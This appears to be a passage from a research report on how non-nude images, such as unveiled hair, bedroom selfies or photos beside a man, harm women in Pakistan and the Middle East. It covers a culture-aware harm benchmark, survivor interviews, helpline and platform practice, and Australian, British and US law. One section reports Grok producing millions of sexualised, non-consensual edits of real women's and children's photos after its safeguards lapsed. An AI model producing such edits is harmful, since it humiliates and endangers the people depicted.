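*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to measuring what a single definition misses. It contains 10,709 image-generation prompts describing scenes that have a harmful meaning in one of six regions but not in most other places. One North American prompt, for example, describes a picnic table laid with fried chicken and watermelon for a single guest, which evokes a racist stereotype. Another 2,648 prompts serve as controls and describe harm that anyone would recognise, such as a hidden camera in a changing room.

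Each culture-specific prompt draws on a symbol or practice that at least two published sources describe as harmful. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, had to accept each symbol or practice. A language model then wrote scenes around it, and native speakers reviewed every prompt that passed an initial screening.

One language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then acted as seven different judges. The team told six of them that they were cultural anthropologists of a particular region and gave them a paragraph of regional knowledge. They told the seventh, the culture-blind judge, that it had no particular cultural background. The judges read a structured description of each scene and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly it was an instance of a named kind of harm. The main measure for a prompt p is

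gap(p) = score from the judge for the prompt's region − score from the culture-blind judge.

On the culture-specific prompts, the regional judges averaged 7.74 and the culture-blind judge 6.92, a gap of +0.82. On the controls, the gap was −0.02. If the regional instructions had only made the model harsher, the control scores should have risen too. The result is fair evidence that a model underrates some harms unless it is given cultural context. Jang and colleagues also report that moderation tools already in use miss much of the culture-specific harm.

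The regional judges were also told to consider subtle and coded meanings, which gave them another advantage. To separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of regional knowledge, the team replaced the East Asian judge's regional paragraph with the European one and changed nothing else. On the East Asian prompts, the judge averaged 7.67 with the East Asian paragraph and 7.16 with the European one, while the culture-blind judge averaged 7.45. This suggests that the right knowledge matters, at least for East Asia, the only region they tested this way.

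The size of the gap also depends on the instructions. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the gap was −0.10 when the team told all the judges to look for coded meanings and warned the regional judges not to inflate their scores. With neither instruction, it was +0.59. Jang and colleagues argue that the hint about coded meanings told the culture-blind judge what to look for. That may be true, but the result also suggests that reminding a model about local meanings could help it catch some of what it misses.

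Most other models gave a smaller gap. On the East Asian prompts, seven of eight alternative models from four model families had gaps between +0.40 and +0.82, and the smallest model had almost none. The direction of the result is therefore much better established than the figure of 0.82.

### Sexual and privacy harm in the Middle East and South Asia

The appendices break the results down by region and kind of harm. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing 60 combinations, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

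| Region | Harm | Prompts | Gap | 95% interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | sexual | 201 | +1.22 | 0.95 to 1.54 | below 0.001 |
| Middle East | privacy | 198 | +0.82 | 0.36 to 1.40 | 0.279 |
| South Asia | sexual | 112 | +0.92 | 0.62 to 1.53 | 0.053 |
| South Asia | privacy | 99 | +0.47 | 0.02 to 0.71 | 0.709 |

All four gaps are positive, but only the one for sexual harm in the Middle East is significant after the correction. The prompts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are variations of one another. The 201 sexual prompts for the Middle East are based on 26 distinct explanations of why something is harmful, and the 112 for South Asia are based on 14.

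The first row may not measure modesty norms. Jang and colleagues suggest that people in the Middle East judge sexual conduct and modesty by their effect on family honour, *'ird*, so one cue can carry several kinds of harm. But they take this explanation from earlier scholarship and didn't test it, and they warn that a gap doesn't show how sensitive a region's people are. The sexual gap was even larger in East Asia, at +1.38. There, they point to sexualised school uniforms, hostess bars and everyday objects that conceal cameras, none of which has much to do with covering the body.

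Across all regions, the gap for sexual harm was +0.90 on the culture-specific prompts and +0.70 on the control prompts, which should need no local knowledge. So the regional judges may mostly have been stricter about sexual content in general. The privacy gap was smaller, but it appeared only on the culture-specific prompts (+0.41, compared with −0.04 on the controls).

The choice of prompts also limits what the gaps can show. The team kept only scenes that are harmful in the target region and unremarkable to outsiders, so some gap was likely from the start, and its size can't show how common such images are on a real platform. But the question put to every judge named the harm to look for, which is probably why the culture-blind judge gave these supposedly ordinary scenes an average of almost 7 out of 10. A filter in use isn't given that information, so the true blind spot could be larger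 than the benchmark suggests.

The benchmark's rules exclude nudity, which helps here because a nudity filter would catch many nude scenes anyway. But the benchmark doesn't seem to contain much about modest dress. Jang and colleagues give no count of the prompts about it, and none of their printed culture-specific examples is about sexual or privacy harm. Clothing in the examples carries a political code or an insult, such as a neo-Nazi number on a cap. The Middle Eastern judge's paragraph of knowledge covers sectarian hatred, blasphemy, jihadist imagery, atrocities, punishments and the morality police. Only the morality police are obviously connected with dress, and the paragraph doesn't mention *awrah* or who may see a woman unveiled.

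The regional groups are broad, so an average for "the Middle East" is a poor guide to what a family in Riyadh would consider harmful. The Middle East group includes Pakistan, while Bangladesh and Indonesia are in the South Asia group. Two Egyptians and one Emirati reviewed the Middle Eastern prompts, and no reviewer came from Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. Across all kinds of harm, the gap was +1.08 on prompts filed under the wider Islamic world but only +0.30 on those tied to particular countries.

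Jang and colleagues would probably have excluded the wedding picture from CuRSE-Bench even if someone had proposed it, because they removed items whose meaning people in the region dispute or that depends strongly on context. Gulf families disagree about how much uncovered hair matters, and the cousin's picture is harmless on her sisters' phones but might not be elsewhere.

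## Images that cause harm and pass as safe

Benchmark makers have reason to leave out pictures like the cousin's, but women who seek help after someone shares a picture of them often describe this kind of picture.

Chayn, an organisation founded by a Pakistani woman, supports survivors of online abuse. It counts any taking, sharing or threatened sharing of a person's image without consent as abuse, whether or not the image shows nudity. Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026) reports on 64 interviews its researchers held between July 2025 and February 2026 with 32 survivors of image-based abuse, 18 other women and members of gender minorities, and 14 experts, including lawyers, officials and people who had worked for social platforms. The participants came from every major region of Pakistan and from Pakistani communities in six other countries.

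The interviewers increasingly asked about "private" images instead of "intimate" ones, because automatic translation often turns "intimate" into an Urdu word for sexual intercourse. Annotation guidelines written for several languages could have the same problem. A labeller asked in Urdu whether a picture is "intimate" may end up answering a question about sex.

### What the women called private

Chayn's *Taxonomy of images and content women consider private, intimate, or harmful* sorts the participants' examples into six categories. The table's last column adds what a system would need to recognise each one.

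| Category | Examples | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and the body | uncovered hair, bare arms, tight clothes, a woman asleep | the image, and often how she normally dresses |
| Behaviour | dancing, smoking, marching in a protest | mostly the image |
| Who appears | a male classmate, a transgender friend | how the people are related |
| Setting | a bedroom, a café known for dates, any street at night | the image and local knowledge |
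| Digital traces | voice notes, faked screenshots of chats | the sound or the text |
| Audience | any picture held by an unrelated man | who has it, and whether she agreed |

A classifier that receives only an image could learn some of the first, second and fourth categories, but not the last.

A picture's setting can matter even when nothing else about it is unusual. A newly married woman took a mirror selfie with her husband, fully dressed, on their way out for the evening. Her extended family objected because she had taken it in the bedroom. Her sister told Chayn that the same picture taken in a restaurant would have been fine.

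The harm an image causes can also depend on who it shows. A queer-looking teacher lost a job after pictures reached a parents' WhatsApp group, and the teacher's friend believed a foreigner could have appeared in the same pictures without trouble. A transgender activist said that a leaked nude may be less dangerous to a transgender person than a picture without the wig they wear in public, but a nudity score would rank the nude as more dangerous.

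The women disagreed about which pictures count as intimate. One survivor in Britain called it "problematic" to treat uncovered hair as intimate, especially in the law of a country that isn't Islamic. She thought such a picture might displease God but did not compare it to sexual content. Another said that if she was comfortable being in a bar, she should also be comfortable with a photograph of herself there. Several said a picture is private when its owner never chose to share it.

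The taxonomy makes more sense as a record of what other people can use against a woman than as a list of things to block. It includes laughing, wearing jeans, having a public profile and being seen by strangers, so a labeller who applied it literally would flag nearly every picture of a woman on the internet. Chayn also lists factors that change the judgement, such as the age of the person judging and whether the family lives in a city or a village.

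### What happened after the pictures spread

The table lists five of the cases in which the picture itself seems to have been harmless by Western standards. The last column applies Hive's written definitions.

| Picture | Who saw it | What followed | Hive's main head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie in a sleeveless top, alone in a bedroom | father, uncles, brother-in-law | lasting damage to her relations with her family | clean, unless the top is low-cut |
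| Fully covered schoolgirl in wet clothes after a swim | an audience at a school event | the room laughed at her | clean, unless the cloth shows what it covers |
| Young woman standing with a boy | her brother | he attacked the boy, and her mother and sister beat her | clean |
| Student smoking in the background of another student's video | her father, after the clip went viral | she left university | clean |
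| Transgender woman before her transition | people at her university | harassment, after which she restarted her degree in another city | clean, if she was clothed |

The selfie belonged to a woman Chayn calls Mahnoor. Her husband went through her phone, cropped her face out of ordinary pictures and placed it next to pictures of male colleagues, friends and students to present as evidence of wrongdoing. She considered the sleeveless selfie the most objectionable picture he found. According to The Express Tribune's *Ayesha Omar reveals how image-based abuse harmed her career, mental well-being*, which summarises a BBC report, the leak also contributed to the breakdown of her later marriage and led to her losing the support of friends.

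Someone filmed Ayesha Omar, the actor in that headline, at a party in Europe without her knowledge. The three-second clip was taken from a private Instagram account, which she thinks was the host's. Omar told Chayn that it circulated for a year and came up again whenever she had new work to promote.

Chayn's full list of consequences includes lost jobs, forced marriage, suicidal crises and fear of being killed. Not all of this is evidence about pictures that filters pass. Two of the most detailed accounts of suicidal thoughts come from a woman whose intimate videos spread widely and another whose intimate photographs ended up on pornographic websites. A nudity classifier might well have flagged the images in both cases. Some other statements are predictions. One woman, for example, said her father would end her education if he saw such a picture. These predictions still matter, because blackmail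 works on people who believe them, but they are weaker evidence of what families do.

The deaths are better documented, though Chayn did not investigate them. A senior official of Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency recalled a case in which relatives killed girls after a video showed them watching a boy dance at a wedding. Chayn also cites a 2023 CBS News report about an 18-year-old woman killed after a doctored photograph of her with her boyfriend went viral. Nobody knows how many such killings there are, because families often hide them and the police often fail to investigate.

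An analyst at the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation with a helpline for online abuse, told Chayn that families may react just as severely to a picture that isn't sexually explicit. Her judgement deserves weight because she has handled many cases, but it doesn't come from comparing otherwise similar cases with explicit and non-explicit pictures. The only percentage comes from a participant who had volunteered with women's organisations and estimated that about 80% of the cases they saw involved pictures without nudity. This is one person's impression, and it can't be used to estimate how many women in Pakistan have been harmed in this way.

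### How the harm spreads through a family

Participants described fathers who could no longer work after a daughter's picture circulated, and sisters who could no longer find husbands. One mother stopped taking her daughter to family gatherings for fear that angry male relatives would attack her. People taunted another woman's brother about her. These accounts match what Abokhodair and Vieweg heard in the Gulf a decade earlier.

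Families can also limit the damage. When a blackmailer sent one survivor's picture to her brother, he listened to her, told her to file a complaint and promised to stand by her. Chayn considers the expectations of a woman's family and social circle the most important influence on how badly she suffers, ahead of class, religion or wealth. If that is right, similar pictures of two women on the same street could have very different consequences, and even a moderator from their city might not be able to tell which woman was in danger.

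Sympathy also depends on how devout a woman seems. One participant remembered that when someone accidentally shared a picture of a friend without her usual headscarf, their whole circle was outraged on her behalf. A woman who dressed less conservatively got no such support, and people said she deserved it. This complicates the idea that a system could protect women if it knew what they normally wear in public. Such a system would flag the first woman's picture as a violation but miss the picture of the second woman, who had less support.

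### What 64 interviews can establish

Chayn began the project because companies wanted to know that the problem existed at scale before they acted on it, but interviews can't show that. Half of the participants were survivors, so the share who had a bad experience can't be used to estimate the share among Pakistani women. People in Chayn's own network suggested some of the interviewees. Chayn also campaigns for platforms to base image removal on consent, so it had an interest in finding cases that nudity rules miss.

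The interviews are much better evidence that such cases exist and of how the harm happens. If even a few of these accounts are accurate, images that are neither nude nor sexual can ruin people's lives. The participants varied widely in region, class and religious views, yet they kept describing the same sequence, in which someone shows an ordinary picture to a relative and tells them what it means.

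Batool, Naseem and Toyama of the University of Michigan studied the disclosure of images with romantic or sexual connotations in Pakistan for *Expanding Concepts of Non-Consensual Image-Disclosure Abuse* (2024). They interviewed 12 victims, 8 relatives and 12 investigators, and watched a law enforcement agency process cases. A poster by Batool lists pictures of men and women holding hands, pictures of people in jeans and sleeveless tops, collages with heart emojis, and normal pictures with derogatory comments. Batool concludes in the study's abstract that such abuse covers much more in Pakistan than in the West and that its effects can be more severe.

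This study is also too small to estimate a rate. But it doesn't depend on Chayn's network, and investigators and relatives had less reason than campaigners to stretch the definition of abuse. In the collages, a heart emoji between two passport photographs is enough to suggest an affair, though no filter would flag either photograph.

Chayn also cites a study by Sambasivan and colleagues, who spoke to 199 women and staff of aid groups in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They found that a stranger just downloading a woman's profile picture could have severe consequences. In Scotland, casework by Amina, a Muslim women's organisation, included pictures of women without a hijab and pictures of bare arms or legs. The similarities suggest that the problem isn't confined to one country. *Non-consensual intimate imagery*, an overview by Lakshané (2024), also notes this and stresses that the meaning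 of an intimate image varies greatly between cultures.

### What helplines see

Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline helps adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. Revenge Porn Helpline's *Culturally Sensitive Cases of Intimate Image Abuse* names four kinds of picture that may be ordinary under British law and still dangerous:

- a woman without her head covering in front of people outside her immediate family;
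- physical contact with someone of the opposite sex, such as a hug;
- tattoos, clothes or places that go against a community's norms;
- anything that reveals a person's sexuality or a relationship they have kept private.

The helpline lists damage to reputation, family conflict and danger to the person's safety as possible consequences. It doesn't give the number of such cases, but it probably wouldn't have written separate advice for them unless its staff thought they happened.

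Even this helpline divides its work by whether an image is sexual. Its staff report private sexual content that someone has posted publicly. For other pictures, it refers people to a sister service, Report Harmful Content, which can take up a case with any of 22 partner platforms after that platform has refused or ignored a request.

Complaint counts would understate the problem in Pakistan even if every helpline published them. Digital Rights Foundation's *Filmed without consent* puts phone ownership at about 52% among women and 81% among men. Chayn adds that more than a third of women who use mobile internet do so on a borrowed device, often under a relative's supervision. A woman whose brother can read her messages would find it hard to report a picture she doesn't want him to see.

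### What happened when women reported pictures

Most survivors in Chayn's study who wanted a picture removed went to the platform first. Participants said that platforms dismissed pictures without sexual content because the rules did not cover them, and that removal could take days while copies spread. Some had no account on the platform, so they could not file a report.

The Digital Rights Foundation often gets better results because several companies treat it as a trusted partner and let it send cases directly to their staff. It told Chayn that TikTok answers nearly all its requests and is relatively willing to remove harmful pictures without nudity, such as an ordinary photograph set to a suggestive song. Meta's automated systems still reject some reports, and the foundation then has to explain the danger to a named employee. Getting YouTube to act takes a lot of work. X used to have a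 functioning channel but closed it. Replies sometimes take a week, by which time a woman's father may have seen the picture.

Few people know this route exists. A former employee of a global social media company guessed that 2% or 3% of Pakistanis know about it. The former employee said the company deliberately did not advertise it, partly so that the unpaid partner organisations would not be overwhelmed or expect money.

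A representative of another large platform told Chayn that its systems remove intimate images shared without consent before any user sees them "98% of the time". That figure can only cover images the company recognises as being in that category. A picture like the cousin's is not, so the company could allow every such picture and still report 98%. The representative acknowledged this gap and said the company had begun to discuss an internal category for "sensitive imagery".

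StopNCII.org, a tool for preventing the spread of intimate images, shows that the obstacle is not always technical. A person who fears a leak uses it to compute a hash, a digital fingerprint of the image, on their own device. They send only the hash, and participating platforms compare it with the hashes of uploaded images. No classifier has to judge what the picture shows, so the method would work equally well for a woman in a sleeveless dress. But the tool accepts only nude or sexual images. (The Revenge Porn Helpline recommends it at the end of its advice on culturally sensitive pictures, most of which would not qualify.)

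Much of the abuse also happens where platforms' filters don't reach. Most of the women mentioned WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted. One man printed a former girlfriend's yoga selfies and other everyday pictures from her private Instagram account and sent them to her parents, so a better definition of "explicit" would not have helped her.

### Grok's edits in January 2026

The pictures in Pakistan were mostly real, so someone had to get hold of them first. Around the turn of 2026, image editing let people make harmful pictures of anyone who had a photograph online. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, gained a feature for altering pictures that people had posted. Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) that users were creating undressed images of women and children on a mass scale. Grok's account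 posted that there had been lapses in its safeguards.

Many of the requests were for bikinis. Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) cites examples the BBC found on X and quotes a woman who felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype" after Grok removed her clothes. The News Minute's *Grok, ‘bikini’ prompts, and the casual dehumanisation of women* describes users who casually typed the instruction under the woman's own post, where others could watch. It argues that their purpose was to humiliate women by acting without their consent, more than to make pornography or extort them.

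The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women, about 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate 65%, or just over three million, for women, men and children together. (65% of 4.4 million is 2.9 million, so the two counts probably started from slightly different totals.) Both are estimates of sexualised imagery, so an edit that removed a woman's headscarf but left her otherwise dressed would count only if the result also looked sexual.

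xAI later restricted the editing of real people into revealing clothing. The table compares that rule, read in its ordinary sense, with Hive's definitions and Bluesky's published rules. Neither of these systems screened Grok's output, and the edits are illustrations.

| Edit to a real woman's photograph | Hive's main head | Bluesky's published rules | Ban on revealing clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
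| All clothes removed | explicit | labelled | presumably covered |
| Dress replaced with a bikini | suggestive | no label | covered |
| Hijab removed, long-sleeved dress unchanged | clean | no label | not covered |
| Sari replaced with jeans and a T-shirt | clean | no label | not covered |
| Hijab added to a woman who doesn't wear one | clean | no label | not covered |
| Clothed man added, holding her hand | clean | no label | not covered |

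A nudity classifier would reliably flag only the first edit. A company could catch the second by also blocking suggestive images, but it would then block real holiday pictures too, because a fake bikini looks like a real one. xAI's rule suits this case better than a nudity threshold because it concerns what someone does to a real person's picture, not just how much skin the result shows.

The rule still depends on what "revealing" means. Some Gulf families consider loose hair or a sleeveless dress revealing, but the third edit would violate the rule only if the rule defined the word that way. The last edit would not violate it under any definition of revealing clothing. That edit resembles what Mahnoor's husband did by hand with cropped photographs. A doctored picture of a couple also preceded the killing that CBS News reported in 2023.

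An image editor has one advantage over a filter that examines a leaked photograph, because it has the original. Let V(I) be the set of body parts, including hair, that are visible in image I. The editor could refuse a request whenever

V(edited image) contains a part that V(original image) does not.

This check would stop the first three edits without anyone having to decide whether hair is intimate in general, because the woman's own picture shows what she had covered. It would also refuse someone who wanted to see herself in a summer dress instead of a winter coat, so it would need an exception for people who edit their own pictures. It would not stop edits that add a hijab or a man.

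### The person shown, her relatives and the viewers

Nearly all the harm in these studies fell on the person shown or on her relatives. The evidence that pictures without nudity can seriously harm the woman in them is fairly strong, because survivors, investigators and helplines in different places describe the same kinds of picture. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The evidence of harm to relatives is somewhat weaker because Chayn learned of their losses mostly from the women, though Batool and colleagues interviewed eight relatives. For edited pictures, by contrast, there are large counts of sexualised images but far less evidence about what happened to the people in them, and the counts don't separate out edits to religious dress.

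None of these studies was designed to measure harm to strangers who saw the pictures. In Chayn's cases, the viewers who objected most were often the ones who punished the woman. A well-known British Pakistani actor estimated that 70% of the hatred she receives comes from women, who tell her she will probably go to hell for baring her shoulders. Her account is good evidence that some viewers object strongly, but it doesn't show that the picture harmed them. The harm ratings in DIVE don't show this kind of harm either, because nobody followed up with the raters.

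A filter built for those offended viewers would hide the actor's pictures, which she chose to publish. It might also hide Mahnoor's sleeveless selfie from strangers, but her husband sent the selfie to her father, uncles and brother-in-law, who would have had good reason to click through a warning.

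## How laws and platform rules define an intimate image

Mahnoor's husband showed her pictures to her relatives himself, so no filter could have stopped him. A law might have deterred him, but few countries have one that treats a sleeveless selfie as intimate. Blum-Dumontet (2026), in *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*, reports that 110 countries had no law against image-based abuse in January 2025. Another 67 had laws that met the standard of the UN's Cybercrime Convention, and 18 had weaker ones. Blum-Dumontet, who leads Chayn's policy work, adds that almost all of these laws cover only nudity and sexual content.

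### The definitions compared

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 is the best-known exception. eSafety, the regulator that enforces it, explains its terms in *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The Open University's *A 'Hierarchy of Justice'* lists what counts as intimate in England and Wales under the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The American column in the table follows the Take It Down Act of 2025.

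| What the image shows | Australia | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare genitals | yes | yes | yes |
| Bare breasts | yes, if the person identifies as female, transgender or intersex | yes | yes, if a female nipple shows and the person is past puberty |
| Sexual activity | yes | yes | yes, if explicit |
| Someone using the toilet | yes | yes | not by itself |
| Someone wrapped in a towel after a shower | probably, as a "state of undress" | no | no |
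| Someone without religious or cultural attire they normally wear in public | yes | no | no |

The American law is the narrowest of the three, but it requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours. British campaigners wanted the same deadline, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a peer citing the American law as the precedent. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, is also aimed at undressing, so it would not obviously cover an app that removed only a headscarf.

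Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 is broader than these laws in one respect. Its section on modesty covers only sexually explicit images, but its section on cyberstalking covers taking a picture of someone and distributing it without their consent in a way that harms them, if the aim is to coerce, intimidate or harass. The picture doesn't have to show nudity. As written, the section could cover someone who photographed the cousin at the wedding party and used the picture against her. But most survivors in Chayn's study tried the platform first when they wanted a picture removed.

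### How Australia's attire clause works

An image is intimate under the Australian clause if it shows a person without a garment or accessory that matters in their religion or culture and that they "consistently" wear in public, and if an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances shown. eSafety gives the examples of a Muslim woman who wears a niqab (a veil that covers the face) and a Sikh man who wears a turban.

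The picture from the women-only wedding party in Riyadh would probably count as an intimate image. The cousin covers her hair in public, and she could expect no unrelated man to see her at the party. She agreed to send the picture to her sisters, but under the guidance a person who consents to limited sharing can still expect the picture to go no further. The law would apply only if she or the person who shared the picture normally lived in Australia.

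Someone who shares such a picture may not know that the woman covers, so the Act treats penalties and removal separately. Posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, carries a civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units (156,500 Australian dollars). For attire images, there is no penalty if the sharer did not know that the person normally wears the attire, but the sharer has to provide evidence of this. eSafety can order the picture's removal either way, normally within 24 hours. It usually asks the platform informally first because this tends to be faster.

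A woman can complain to eSafety without first reporting the picture to the platform or knowing who posted it. This would help the survivors in Chayn's study who had no account on the platform where their picture appeared. eSafety's powers are much weaker in private chats. eSafety generally cannot take regulatory action when an unknown blackmailer has sent a picture only by private message.

The clause also leaves out many of the pictures in Chayn's taxonomy. It doesn't cover a picture of a woman smoking, standing next to a boy, or sitting fully dressed in her bedroom. It covers a sleeveless selfie only if the missing sleeves are part of attire of religious or cultural significance. A woman who covers her hair in front of some men but not others might struggle to show that she does so "consistently".

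Australia's experience shows that a legislature can write such a definition and attach workable safeguards to it. There seems to be no published count of how often eSafety has used the clause, so it is hard to tell how many women it has helped.

### The British argument, from 2021 to 2024

In 2021 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, held a consultation on intimate images. It asked whether new offences should cover images that only particular religious groups consider intimate, when the perpetrator knows that the person shown sees them that way.

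Muslim Women's Network UK's *Written Evidence to the Law Commission* (2021) argued strongly that the law should cover images considered intimate in the victim's religion or culture. In the charity's helpline cases, the victim and perpetrator mostly came from similar backgrounds, so the perpetrator usually knew what a picture would mean. To protect people who made honest mistakes, the charity proposed that courts ask how a reasonable person with the defendant's knowledge would have seen the image. It also conceded that a woman may not consider a picture intimate herself but may know that her family will.

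One of its cases shows how much damage a picture can do even when the person in it is largely covered. At a wedding, a bridesmaid photographed another guest who was changing and was in her petticoat and bra. People later used the picture to suggest that the bridesmaid's brother had seen the guest naked, and pressured the guest into breaking off her engagement and marrying him. The definition that Parliament later adopted might cover this picture because of the bra, but it would not if the guest had already put on her blouse.

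The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation response* (2021) recommended a definition that took account of the context and surroundings in which a picture shows a woman, as well as her clothing.

The commission turned these proposals down in July 2022. In the summary of its final report, the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse*, it accepted that such images can cause serious harm but gave several reasons not to include them:

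- a definition that depends on personal belief could make the offence too broad and uncertain;
- people may have reasons other than religion for considering an image intimate, so singling out religion would be inconsistent;
- prosecutors would find it hard to prove that the person sharing the image knew what it meant, and without that knowledge the conduct isn't blameworthy enough to be a crime.

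The commission wanted a definition based on what the image itself shows. It excluded anything people ordinarily see on a public street, such as kissing or a man's bare chest, but made an exception to protect breastfeeding women. Uncovered hair is an ordinary sight on British streets, so such a definition was unlikely to include it.

The commission's point about religion is easy to answer, since a law can mention culture too, as Australia's does. Australia's clause also avoids much of the uncertainty because it depends on what a woman wears in public, which witnesses can describe, and not on how she feels about the picture. But that precision also excludes the woman standing next to a boy. A definition broad enough to include her would be much closer to what the commission feared.

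What the defendant knew is a more serious problem in criminal law than in the Australian scheme. The commission recommended up to six months in prison for the basic offence, so making defendants prove their ignorance would be harsher than in a civil penalty dispute. Still, knowledge would be easy to prove in many cases. A man who threatens to show a woman's community a picture of her without her hijab must know what it means, or he would have no reason to make the threat.

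Jess Phillips, then an opposition MP, described such a threat in January 2024 when she proposed adding these images to a criminal justice bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2024). A pregnant Muslim woman's abusive partner had photographed her without her hijab and threatened to send the pictures to her ex-husband and her community. A charity helped her, and she moved to a new home, but the police did not take the threat seriously.

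Laura Farris, then a Conservative minister, refused the change. According to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2024), Farris argued that a criminal law must apply equally to everyone, so an image must be recognisably intimate even to a sender who doesn't know the person in it. She said a stranger wouldn't see anything intimate in a picture of a woman's hair, and even a stranger who knew the woman was Muslim couldn't be sure it was intimate, since some Muslim women don't cover their hair. Farris added that blackmail and coercive control were already crimes. Phillips replied that many people in her constituency would understand such a picture immediately.

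Both were right about different people. The stranger in Farris's example needs protection from prosecution, but a rule that required knowledge would provide it. Farris's point about existing crimes is stronger, because the partner in Phillips's case could perhaps have been prosecuted under them. The police response suggests that this doesn't always happen, although a new offence might not have made the same officers take her more seriously.

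### The Committee's proposal and the current law

The bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election, and Phillips later became safeguarding minister in the new Labour government. In March 2025, the MPs on the Women and Equalities Committee took up the idea in *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse*. Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice* reproduces the definition the committee recommended. The wording is very close to Australia's, but it refers to attire a person "commonly" wears, which is slightly looser than Australia's "consistently".

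Islam Channel's *Owning non-consensual images of Muslim women without hijabs should be criminal offence* quotes a passage from the Committee about photographs of people without their religious clothing "or with their arm around another person". The Committee wrote that sharing either kind "can be disastrous for the victim", but its proposed definition covers only photographs of people without their religious clothing.

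The Committee also wanted to criminalise possessing intimate images without consent, according to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025). Together, the two proposals could have criminalised people just for keeping a picture of a woman without her hijab. For example, a cousin might have old family photographs on her phone that another woman in the family no longer wants anyone to have. It is more reasonable to worry about criminalising too many people for possessing images than for deliberately sharing them.

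In its response, published by the Women and Equalities Committee on 20 May 2025, the government declined to extend the definition, citing over-criminalisation. According to SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse*, the government rejected 14 of the Committee's 19 recommendations wholly or in part. On possession, the government argued that it would be difficult to establish whether someone held an image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent.

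Sarah Owen, who chaired the Committee, replied in June in a letter titled *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (Women and Equalities Committee, 2025). She called for a civil process to get images removed and more time to prosecute people who share them, but did not press the point about religious dress. Her letter also bears on the definition, because she wrote that an image shared without consent "cannot be objectively assessed as such from the image alone", so someone must take a second step to establish consent.

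A stranger also can't tell whether a picture of a naked woman came from her own public portfolio or from a stolen phone. To deal with this, English courts consider what the person who shared it reasonably believed. An attire clause would add a second fact that the picture doesn't show, but courts already have to deal with one.

The government has since acted on some of the Committee's other complaints. In November 2025 it proposed allowing prosecutions up to three years after someone takes or shares an intimate image. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2026), a Home Office minister sets out a duty on platforms and search services to remove reported images, or stop listing them, within 48 hours. The bill containing these changes became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

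The Act changes the intimate-image offences but not the list of what counts as intimate. The removal duty also depends on that list, because the text printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) defines "intimate image content" as content that amounts to the existing sharing offence. So if someone posts the wedding picture in Britain, the cousin can't use the 48-hour rule.

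Parliament made one addition against the Law Commission's advice. Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of sharing a picture of someone that has, or appears to have, semen on it. The commission had left such pictures out because the underlying photograph isn't intimate. So Parliament was willing to protect people from the abuse of ordinary photographs, at least when a stranger could see the abuse in the picture. As of July 2026, the offence had not come into force.

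The commission had also asked the government to consider whether the law did enough about honour-based abuse, including the sharing of pictures of people kissing or drinking alcohol. It noted that revealing a woman's dating profile or address could put her in the same danger. In response, the government said it planned to define honour-based abuse in statute and issue guidance that public authorities must take into account. This may help the police recognise threats they have been missing, but it won't get a picture taken down.

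### Meta's rule on unveiled women

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a rule on pictures of unveiled women that doesn't depend on nudity. The rule is part of a policy on "outing", which means exposing someone as a member of a group in a way that endangers them. The Oversight Board's *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* gives two versions of the rule. In 2023, Meta could remove content that endangered unveiled women by "revealing their images without [a] veil against their will or without permission". Meta later replaced this with a ban on outing unveiled women, with outing defined as "exposing the identity of a person and putting them at risk of harm".

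Under the old version, a post broke the rule if it revealed the picture without the woman's permission and put her at risk. The new version, read literally, also requires the post to reveal who she is. It might not cover a man who posts his former wife's picture in a group of her relatives, because they already know who she is, though he may put her in serious danger. Meta might still apply the rule to him, but the earlier wording fitted his case better.

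Ordinary moderators can't apply the rule. Meta enforces it only "on escalation", meaning that a specialised team reviews the post with additional context and consults people who know the situation. This makes sense, because someone has to establish whether the woman agreed and whether she is in danger. But if she uses the report button, her report may never reach that team, which may be partly why the Digital Rights Foundation so often has to explain the danger to a named Meta employee.

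The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered the rule in a case from July 2023. An Instagram user had reposted a video of a man confronting a woman on an Iranian street because she was not wearing a hijab. A supporter of the Iranian government seems to have shared the video first. The Instagram user praised the woman and wrote that she had been arrested. Meta removed the post because it took a phrase in the caption as a threat against the man. After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that the phrase was a figure of speech and restored the post.

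Meta also decided that the post didn't out the woman. The Board agreed, because her identity was already widely known and she had already been arrested. The post might even have protected her. Experts told the Board that Iranian protesters often circulate the names and pictures of arrested women to pressure the authorities to keep them safe.

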